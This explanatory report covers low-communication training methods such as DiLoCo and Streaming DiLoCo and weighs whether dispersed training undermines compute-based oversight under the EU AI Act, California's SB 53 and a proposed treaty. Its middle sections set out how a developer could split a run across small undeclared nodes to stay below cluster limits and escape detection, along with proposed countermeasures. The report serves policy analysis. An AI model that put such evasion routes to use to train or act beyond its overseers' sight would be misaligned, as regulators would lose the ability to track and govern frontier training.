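# Training frontier AI on many small, dispersed clusters, and what it means for oversight of computing power

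## Why frontier training is concentrated, and how oversight relies on it

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Companies have mostly housed those chips in a few very large data centres because chips training the same model must exchange huge volumes of data, which would take far longer than the computation itself over ordinary internet connections. Much of what governments have done or might do to oversee frontier AI relies on this concentration. For example, a regulator who wants to know who is training large models can start with a short list of data centres.

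Low-communication training methods, which greatly cut the data that separated machines must exchange, cast doubt on whether oversight can keep relying on concentrated training. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often reduce the exchange by a factor of up to 500, which could make training possible at typical internet speeds. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier.

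### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training software runs a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, through the model and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then works backwards through the same arithmetic to calculate, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight alone changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is called the gradient. The software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million. Epoch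 AI calculates that this took roughly 235,000 updates.

Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The six counts the operations per parameter per token: about two in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and about four in the backward pass. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, such as DeepSeek-V3, *N* counts only the parameters in use. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on chips spread over several continents, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 10^15 operations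 a second at 16-bit precision. Even at that nominal speed, which no chip sustains in practice, one H100 would need almost two years for INTELLECT-1 and more than three centuries for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

So the chips have to share the work, most commonly through data parallelism. Each of several groups of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own slice of the batch. If 64 replicas evenly divide a batch of 64 million tokens, each computes a gradient from one million tokens, but the run needs the average over all 64 million. Every replica therefore sends out its gradient and waits for the average before changing its weights. Without this step, the replicas would become slightly different models after one update and drift further apart with every batch. Low-communication methods allow some drift and correct it at intervals. Conventional training prevents it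 by exchanging gradients at every update, and each replica's gradient contains one number for every weight in the model.

### Why slow links rule out the conventional method

Links between servers in a training data centre commonly carry 400 gigabits a second or more, over 6,000 times the roughly 60 megabits a second that Epoch AI gives for a typical home upload. In the same analysis, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such a home connection would take about 5,000 years for communication alone. Each update requires sending and receiving a gradient of 671 billion 32-bit numbers, about 43 trillion bits in total, which takes eight days at 60 megabits a second, and the run has 235,000 updates. A single 400-gigabit link can carry the same exchange in under two minutes, and a data centre has thousands of links to divide it among.

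If each exchange must take no more than ten minutes, the largest model that home connections can handle has about 600 million parameters, around a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size. These figures assume the naive method, which no serious internet project uses. They explain why large-scale training developed in data centres, but they are not an upper limit for better methods.

### What concentration gives regulators

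Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make computing power a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or finished models. Authorities can detect it, because training requires physical facilities that use a lot of electricity. They can restrict access to it through export controls and licences on advanced chips. They can also quantify it, and the number of operations used in training roughly indicates what a model will be able to do.

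Size strengthens the first two properties. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is enough chips to match the computing speed of one H100). Few organisations can afford anything on that scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, excluding construction and electricity. They judge that a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its physical footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. These judgements are informed opinion, as they cite no trial of finding such sites. Satellites help by taking ordinary images of construction and infrared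 images of waste heat.

A heat signature can lead inspectors to a site, but they still have to go in to find out what it is being used for. Ansari notes that climate simulation and other heavy computing also draw sustained power, and that nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting AI training this way. For rented chips, a second source is the records that cloud companies already keep for billing. These show how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected, but each company has records only of its own customers.

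### Rules on total training compute

Lawmakers have based two kinds of rules on these properties, and the two are easy to confuse. A training-compute threshold imposes duties, or a ban, based on the total FLOP used to train a model. A cluster threshold imposes duties based on the amount of hardware in a cluster, whatever its owner does with it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The provision took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The threshold is unchanged after the 2026 amendments, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The Commission can amend the threshold,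 and it can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only an indication of whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts computing used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Any developer over the threshold must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents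 within 15 days. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, chiefly to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. From 2027, a state agency must review each year whether the definitions still fit.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, is far stricter, but it is only a proposal. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal, and as of mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better algorithms will get more capability out of the same compute. They concede that the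 political will for such a treaty does not currently exist.

Other proposals would set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them, and only four specify numerical thresholds. The thresholds for their outright bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

### Rules on clusters

The best-known cluster threshold is no longer in force. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report any large computing cluster they acquired or possessed, including its location and total computing power. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster qualified if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000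 H100-equivalents. The order also set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

The treaty draft sets its cluster threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, several thousand times lower. Anything larger would have to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. The number follows from the ban on large runs. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that do useful work half the time, which they call realistic but optimistic, and which comes to about 10^15 useful operations a second for each H100. Carrying the same assumption through to the other thresholds, and supposing that the chips lose nothing by working together, gives these times:

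| Total training compute | 16 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (treaty draft: monitoring begins) | 1 week | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (treaty draft: ban begins) | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | 200 years | 3 years | 12 days |

Breaking the ban with 16 chips would take two years, which the drafters regard as impractical. But if 63 such groups, with about 1,000 chips in total, could train one model over the internet without losing efficiency, it would take only 12 days, and a limit on each group would protect very little. Much of the policy therefore depends on an engineering question, which is how much efficiency the groups would lose.

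Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem by defining a cluster to include chips in different places if their owner has "networked [them] to perform workloads together". A separate clause forbids breaking up a cluster to escape the rules. A dispersed network above the limit would therefore be just as illegal under the treaty as a single large data centre. The executive order's definition, by contrast, covered only machines within one data centre.

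### What splitting the hardware changes

Training-compute thresholds still apply to a run divided among many sites. The EU text refers to the cumulative computation used for training, California counts every stage, and neither makes an exception based on where the chips are. A company that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP across forty sites has the same duties in Europe as one that uses the same amount in a single building.

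There has been at least one exception. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Until the department set its own definition, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre. A run of any size spread over several sites would not have counted. The drafters seem to have assumed that such a large run would happen in one place.

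Even where the duty to report survives, authorities may not find out about a run. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, and none of them has an independent technical means of checking whether a reported total is right or whether a developer has left a run out. The location of a company's chips matters only if the company does not report honestly, because the authorities then have to notice the run some other way, and a large, hot, expensive building is the easiest thing to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that verification should follow chips through their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because many data centres may come to act as one.

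How much visibility regulators lose depends on who splits the training. In multi-site training, one operator trains one model across several large data centres. Kryś and colleagues, who call this "distributed" training, name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Operators split runs this way to get enough electricity. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, as much as 80,000 households use, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain at one site. Regulators lose little visibility in this case, because each site is still enormous and the operator is a well-known firm. The main problem is that rules defining a cluster by a single address no longer work.

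In decentralized training, many independent owners, either volunteers or paid contributors, pool their hardware over the internet. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research organise and publicise such runs, so the main concern is who is responsible for them rather than secrecy. Kryś and colleagues describe a network that machines can join without anyone's permission and that keeps running when some drop out, leaving no central party that could be told to stop. No training project had achieved this when they wrote in 2025, though some had declared it as their aim. California's law covers whoever "initiated the training", which identifies a responsible party as long as a start-up launches the run.

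The remaining possibility is that a single actor trains on an undeclared network of small nodes. A node is a self-contained group of chips at one place, with slower links to the others. Dispersed training means training on many small nodes, whoever owns them. Kryś and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a customer splits one run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. They think low-communication methods have made this much more feasible, but are unsure whether anyone will try it. The possibility of a covert network matters more under stricter rules. Scher and Thiergart argue that developers will keep doing large runs in a few big data centres while those runs are legal, and that covert dispersal starts to make sense once a treaty forbids them.

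Some proposals would go further than thresholds and confine frontier development to one or a few joint international projects under supervision. This would work only if nobody outside those projects could secretly train a comparable model. If someone did so on an undeclared network of clusters, the supervisors would have no known firm or public project to question.

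## Four views on whether dispersed training defeats oversight

Researchers, companies and policy writers disagree about whether anyone could train a comparable model on such a network, and about what governments should do if so. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, makes the disputed claim that nobody can buy or run the chips for advanced training without attracting notice.

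Several start-ups are trying to make that claim false. Some critics of regulation think it was a weak basis for rules anyway. A researcher at Epoch AI expects frontier training to stay in large data centres for the rest of this decade. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a determined developer could already train large models undetected, but that governments can do something about it.

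### Decentralized training will rival the large laboratories, and should

Alexander Long works at Pluralis, a start-up that trains models on many people's machines at once. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, replies to four objections: that internet links are too slow, that small devices cannot handle large models, that the cost will always be higher, and that no network can grow large enough. The investor Jake Brukhman brought the argument up to date in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). Together they argue as follows:

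1. Slow links are a problem for methods designed for data centres, and researchers can design others. Long cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters that researchers trained over 200-megabit connections with roughly a twofold slowdown. Small devices can take part too, because one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B fits in about 2 gigabytes of memory.
2. The quality of a model matters more than the cost of training it. Users can switch easily, so the best model wins most of the market and spreads its training cost over more use.
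3. A network that pays its members can gather more computing power than any company. Bitcoin's miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. By Long's figures, the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw 240 megawatts.
4. The network can be useful while it is still small. Many users want specialised models, which take less computing power, and training them requires the same infrastructure as a frontier run.
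5. The alternative is worse. Long expects the profits from AI to go otherwise to a few companies that are already enormous. Brukhman adds that open models cost a great deal to build and almost nothing to copy, so their makers need another source of income. He would pay everyone who contributes computing power, using crypto as the payment system.

Long says plainly what Pluralis is for: an open, uncensored and publicly owned competitor to the "emerging oligopoly" of large developers.

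The people making this case stand to profit from it. Kryś and colleagues list funding of $7.6 million for Pluralis, $20 million for Prime Intellect and $43 million for Gensyn, another company in the field. They also cite Prime Intellect's goal of training models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Nous Research and Prime Intellect have each built a network for decentralized training, though Prime Intellect used centralized hardware for its later, larger model, INTELLECT-3, according to Epoch AI. Brukhman invests in crypto businesses, and his plan depends on crypto.

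Brukhman goes too far when he writes that every major objection has fallen. The runs he cites produced models with 8 billion and 72 billion parameters, but the regulatory thresholds are set in total operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as many operations as the largest conventional ones. Brukhman accepts that decentralized training is behind, but expects it to catch up because it is growing about four times as fast. He takes that comparison from Epoch AI, whose own analysis is much more cautious.

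### Compute thresholds are a poor basis for regulation

In 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball used his newsletter to argue against thresholds, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Split training was only part of his case:

1. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more developers every year, including small ones. To spare them, governments have to keep raising it.
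2. Developers also learn to do more with less. By Ball's account, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. A threshold that keeps rising soon exempts models with the abilities it used to cover.
3. New methods can make the measure obsolete. OpenAI's o1 models gave better answers when they had more time to reason, and that computing power does not count as training.
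4. If cloud companies need to check only their largest customers, a developer can avoid the checks by dividing a run among several facilities.
5. Almost everyone in the field would gain from making split training work. Large companies cannot get enough electricity at one site, most universities have a few hundred chips at best, and Chinese developers face US export controls. Progress is therefore likely.

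Ball concluded that governments should assume by default that they do not control AI, and should build the laws and institutions needed to keep order in a world with AI. He warned that trying to control it would push development out of sight, much as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. He accepted thresholds only temporarily, to get the leading companies to talk to the US government about their safety plans.

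The first three steps do not depend on splitting training runs, and Ball was unsure about the rest. He did not know whether developers could combine data centres owned by different companies or mix different kinds of chip. Later runs have largely resolved both doubts, though at scales well below the frontier. The 72-billion-parameter model that Brukhman cites was trained on independently owned computers, and Pluralis's run of June 2026 combined high-end machines with gaming hardware. Legislators have kept using thresholds, but the revenue test in California's SB 53 addresses part of Ball's worry about small developers.

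Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has a broader objection. When he writes of "distributed computing", he does not mean low-communication training. He means the whole worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, and Mueller, in *It's Just Distributed Computing*, make an argument that would apply even if every frontier model came out of one building:

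1. "AI" is a label for many different applications of that system. Nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing computing in general.
2. A government that wanted to control AI capabilities as such would need control over all four parts of the system.
3. No state has authority over the whole system, and states compete with one another.
4. Controls on that scale would do serious damage to free expression, competition and innovation. Governments should regulate particular applications instead.

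Mueller's institute, the Internet Governance Project, has since applied this to proposals for a pause. On 4 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. The institute's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) replies with a passage first published in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. It argues that even if authorities could reliably detect every violation, the governments that complied could not force a powerful state to stop. Research on verification might help, but persuading rival states to commit is harder, which the institute says it learned from its own efforts to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller also rejects the fears behind such proposals and traces those fears to three related fallacies about artificial general intelligence.

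Mueller's claim that general rules on AI require control of all computing is the most open to challenge. Frontier training uses a narrow class of expensive chips, and a rule can cover those chips without covering ordinary computers. But the claim gets stronger as thresholds get lower. A reporting rule for clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents affects a handful of companies, while the treaty draft's limit of 16 would affect many more owners.

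### Dispersed training works, but will stay behind the frontier

Jaime Sevilla, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of December 2025, largely agrees with Pluralis about the engineering. He disagrees about where it will lead:

1. Slow links will probably not limit the size of decentralized runs any time soon. Developers have several ways of reducing communication and have only begun to combine them. Unreliable machines and untrusted contributors cause further difficulties, which good engineering can overcome.
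2. The richest companies have little reason to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres. That leaves the method to smaller companies, which have to attract other people's hardware.
3. Those companies can reach only a fraction of the world's chips. Their largest runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against a recent rate of about fivefold at the frontier. Even if both trends continued, catching up would take five and a half years.
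4. Matching the frontier in computing power would still not produce an equal model, because the methods that save communication also cost some quality.

If Sevilla is right, governments can keep overseeing the frontier by watching a few large companies. But he expects decentralized runs to remain fairly close behind, and thinks they could lead to larger models whose weights anyone can download. Rules enforced through large data centres would miss any model small enough for such projects to train, and that size limit is growing.

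An earlier version of this view appeared in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in March 2025, where the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil called frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. He thought several small data centres might manage it. Nine months later, Sevilla considered slow links manageable even for thousands of separate machines. The prediction that decentralized training would lag remains, but it now depends on the supply of chips.

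The same article gives a second reason for calm, from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power. They argue that oversight depends on who owns the chips, regardless of how many buildings house them. Only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power for a frontier model, so governments can track their purchases. If cloud companies shared their records, they could expose a customer who split a training run among them.

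Transformer also reports that anyone building a hidden network would need either sites too large to conceal or conspicuous new fibre-optic cables between small ones. The argument about cables is now much weaker, because low-communication methods can use ordinary connections. The article also warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks, needs fewer exchanges between chips and might make dispersal easier. Erdil said researchers did not yet understand this well.

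### The rules have a gap, and governments can close it

Sevilla writes about companies that recruit contributors in public. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers a rich developer who buys the chips and keeps the run secret. Robi Rahman works at MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty with the 16-chip limit, and he tests that limit among others:

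1. Authorities cannot enforce rules on models and hardware that they do not know about.
2. The signs that give away a large data centre, such as its heat, would not reveal a node small enough to stay under the treaty's limit.
3. Many such nodes together could exceed the training-compute thresholds in the treaty draft, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Rahman's cost model suggests that reaching the EU threshold this way would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster, which a rich developer could pay.
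4. Developers have no good reason to pay that today. Strict rules would give them one.
5. A split run needs more chips, more sites and more staff than a single data centre. Governments could use this against the developer by tracking chips, rewarding informants and inspecting suspected sites at short notice.

Rahman therefore wants to amend the rules, whereas Ball and Mueller would look for something else to base them on. He has an institutional interest in this answer, because the gap threatens his institute's treaty and the amendments would keep it workable.

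His conclusions are also stronger than his analysis in two places. He writes that dispersed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold, but the largest run he models uses 10^26 FLOP, and at least one proposed ban starts at 10^27. He also writes that the combined measures would let oversight continue "without loopholes", although he rates none of them above medium effectiveness against a state. Some of the measures would take years to put in place. Ansari reports an estimate that the on-chip controls most needed for treaties would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

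### Where the views agree, and what divides them

Nobody claims that a dispersed network has already matched the largest training runs. Sevilla, Long and Rahman all think much larger dispersed runs are technically possible, but accept that splitting a run loses some efficiency. Few worry much about a well-known company dividing a run among its own data centres. Ball wrote that he did not worry much about OpenAI hiding its computing power, and Heim and Pilz thought such companies easy to monitor. Ball, Sevilla and Rahman also agree that enforcement based only on large data centres will miss some models.

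The four views differ on how much efficiency a developer loses by splitting a training run, how many chips anyone outside the leading companies could gather, whether authorities could find the hardware or the people running it, and whether a model behind the frontier matters. The table shows the answers each view depends on.

| | Efficiency lost | Chips obtainable | Detection | Models behind the frontier |
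|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Brukhman | Little enough for a larger network to make up | More than a leading company can assemble | Not important, as the runs are public, provided no government can shut the network down | Useful on the way, but the aim is to build the best |
| Ball | Little enough to make splitting practical | Enough to pass a threshold | Too unreliable to base rules on | They matter, because smaller models soon gain the same abilities |
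| Mueller | Any answer will do | Any answer will do | Too intrusive, and of little use without enforcement | The application matters, not the distance from the frontier |
| Sevilla | Any loss helps, but the case does not need a large one | Far fewer than the leading companies use | The leading companies stay easy to watch | They must matter less, if watching those companies is to be enough |
| Rahman | Little enough to afford, but enough to require noticeable extra hardware | Enough to pass a fixed threshold | Poor today, good enough with new measures | They matter once they pass the threshold |

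The answers on efficiency and chips depend on each other. A network that wastes half its computing power needs twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time. Long's argument can therefore hold even with a heavy loss, if he is right that a decentralized network could grow as large as Bitcoin's. Rahman's argument depends on a moderate loss. If splitting a run wasted almost no computing power, a secret developer would need few extra chips and would leave fewer traces. If it wasted far more than he estimates, hardly anyone would try it, and the gap he describes would not matter much.

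Engineering evidence can do the least to settle the dispute with Mueller. A cheap and reliable way to locate every advanced chip would answer one of Ball's objections and make Rahman's remedies much easier to apply, but it would not answer Mueller's question about who would make a powerful state comply.

Sevilla and Rahman, by contrast, could both be right, because Sevilla compares dispersed runs with a moving frontier, while Rahman compares them with fixed legal thresholds. Sevilla considers a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP to be in GPT-4's generation and no longer enough to reach the frontier. But the same run would be twice the EU's threshold and twenty times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

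## How DiLoCo trains one model on separated machines

DiLoCo lets each replica make hundreds of updates on its own and then merges the results, instead of exchanging gradients after every update. Both parts of the idea are older than today's large language models.

### Local SGD

DiLoCo descends directly from local SGD. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic procedure of calculating a gradient and adjusting the weights. In local SGD, several workers start from the same weights, and each runs this procedure on its own examples. After *H* steps, they average their weights and continue from the average. If *H* is 1, this is ordinary data parallelism, because averaging the weights after one step gives the same result as averaging the gradients. If *H* covers the whole training run, the workers average only once, at the end.

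Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, asked whether *K* workers that average only occasionally are really *K* times as fast as one. Even for convex problems, where the error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, nobody had settled this. In a bowl, the average of several solutions has no more error than the solutions have on average, but that does not make it *K* times better. Stich proved that the full speedup is possible for a well-behaved class of convex problems, as long as the workers do not wait too long between averages. The longest safe interval grows in proportion to

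$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{K b}}$$

where *T* is the number of steps each worker takes and *b* the number of examples in each step. A run four times as long allows an interval twice as long, while four times as many workers halve it.

The proof uses an imaginary model whose weights are always the average of all the workers' weights, although nobody calculates that average between exchanges. Stich showed that this model improves almost exactly as in conventional training if the workers stay close to it. Their mean squared distance from it is at most 4η²G²H², where η is the step size, G is the upper limit on the size of the gradients, and H is the interval between exchanges. Doubling the interval can therefore quadruple the squared distance, but halving the step size cancels this out.

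Stich tested local SGD on a small problem, a statistical classifier with 300 input features and about 50,000 examples. His proof does not cover neural networks, whose error has many low points rather than one. In an early large test in 2021, researchers used local SGD for image recognition, got worse models with 16 or more workers, and concluded that the method had trouble at scale, according to *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023).

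### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept the structure of local SGD but changed how each replica trains and how the replicas merge. Call the shared weights θ and suppose there are *k* replicas. One round works as follows:

1. Every replica *i* receives a copy of the shared weights from the previous round, θ^(t−1).
2. Each replica takes *H* inner steps on its own share of the data with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. (An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the weights.) It ends up with its own weights, θ_i^(t).
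3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient:

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}$$

4. The replicas send out their pseudo-gradients and average them:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i^{(t)}$$

5. A second optimizer, Nesterov momentum, uses the average to take one outer step. In its common form it keeps a running total *v* of past pseudo-gradients, which fades by a factor μ each round, and moves the shared weights by an amount that depends on both the new average and the total:

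$$v^{(t)} = \mu v^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}$$

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu v^{(t)}\right)$$

6. The new shared weights go back to all replicas, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and, after 500 inner steps, is 0.80 in one replica and 0.90 in another. The pseudo-gradients are 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.15. Local SGD would set the weight to 0.85. DiLoCo, with the values Douillard and colleagues chose (η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9), moves it by 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 0.20, to 0.80. In the next round, the running total makes the change larger if the replicas move the weight in the same direction again, and smaller if they reverse.

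The inner optimizer, AdamW, works with ordinary gradients, which are noisy and differ greatly in size from one weight to another, so it adjusts the step for each weight separately. The outer optimizer made only 128 updates in the main experiment, each using pseudo-gradients that sum up hundreds of inner steps. Douillard and colleagues chose Nesterov momentum for the outer optimizer because it worked best. Plain averaging did worse, and so did Adam, a close relative of AdamW that was unstable in this role. The researchers guess that Nesterov's correction helps especially when each update covers so many steps.

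AdamW also keeps two running averages for every weight. Each replica stores its own averages without sharing them, because sharing would have tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement.

### The original experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model conventionally for 24,000 steps, then trained eight replicas of it for another 64,000 steps each, with an exchange every 500 steps. To make the task harder, they sorted the text by content so that each replica trained on a different kind. They compared the result with conventional training by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A model with a perplexity of 15 predicts, on average, as well as if it were guessing among 15 equally likely tokens.

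| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Computation | Time | Exchange between replicas | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Conventional, with batches eight times as large | 8× | 1× | Every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 8× | 1× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| Conventional, with eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than the conventional method that used the same computation in the same time, with 1/500 of the communication. Part of that advantage probably comes from the outer optimizer rather than from training on separated machines, because adding outer steps to a single replica also improved the model. In the last row, however, the same computation produced a better model than DiLoCo when the steps ran one after another instead of side by side. Douillard and colleagues explain that DiLoCo's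 outer steps behave as if the batch were too large, which wastes some computation and data.

The method tolerated a good deal of disruption. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. When each replica had a 50% chance of missing each exchange, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, even with the sorted text. Replicas could also join or leave during the run, and the final model's quality depended on the total amount of computation rather than on when it was available.

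Beyond a certain point, however, extra replicas helped little. Going from 8 to 64 took eight times the computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Douillard and colleagues noted that the leading models of 2023 were about a thousand times larger than theirs. They expected DiLoCo to do better on larger models but had not tested this.

### What fewer exchanges save

Epoch AI's example of a 671-billion-parameter model on 60-megabit home connections shows how much the method could save in principle. If the replicas exchange data only every 500 steps, just 470 of the 235,000 exchanges remain. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 then cuts the length of each exchange by a factor of eight. (Epoch AI puts the saving from 8-bit and 4-bit numbers at two to four times, but its example starts from 32 bits, so the saving is four to eight times.)

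| Method | Exchanges | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every update, 32-bit numbers | 235,000 | 8 days | 5,000 years |
| Exchange every 500 updates, 32-bit numbers | 470 | 8 days | 11 years |
| Exchange every 500 updates, 4-bit numbers | 470 | 25 hours | 16 months |

Sixteen months is still slow, but no longer absurd. At one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for a business connection, the same 470 exchanges would take about a month.

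This calculation covers only communication, not hardware, and it assumes that taking 500 steps between exchanges would do no more harm to this model than to one several thousand times smaller. At 32-bit precision, the weights and AdamW's running averages alone take up about 8 terabytes, the memory of roughly 100 H100s. No household has that many, and a site that did would be unlikely to rely on a home connection. Such a site would also have about six times the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Basic DiLoCo therefore removes the need for fast links between replicas, but each replica of a very large model still needs a sizeable cluster unless several nodes can share it.

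### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the total data the replicas exchange, but not the connection speed they need during each exchange. The replicas send nothing for hundreds of steps, then send the whole model at once, and their chips stand idle until the new weights arrive. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the exchange in three ways.

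They first divided the model into fragments of three layers each, which the replicas synchronize in turn. If a model has two fragments and *H* is 100, the replicas might exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so the replicas send the same total amount of data, but in smaller batches. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so the peak amount sent at once falls by a factor of eight.

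They also let the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. The new shared version arrives τ steps later, by which time each replica has changed its own copy. The replica then mixes the two:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{shared}}$$

With α at 0.5 this is a simple average, and with α at 0 the replica discards the changes it made to that fragment while waiting. In a test on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the error by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of no more than five steps, because longer delays saved little more time.

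Finally, the replicas send each number of the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its rough size as a power of two. They use full 32-bit precision to add up the numbers they receive. Shrinking the pseudo-gradient by setting small or randomly chosen numbers to zero worked much less well in the same tests.

The largest comparison used a model with one billion parameters, 250 billion tokens and an exchange of each fragment every 100 steps:

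| | Conventional | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged | 4,418 terabytes | 11 terabytes |
| Estimated time with unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 hours | 6.75 hours |
| Estimated time at 1 gigabit a second | 1,097 hours | 8.75 hours |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| Score on ARC-Easy, school science questions | 44.2% | 41.9% |

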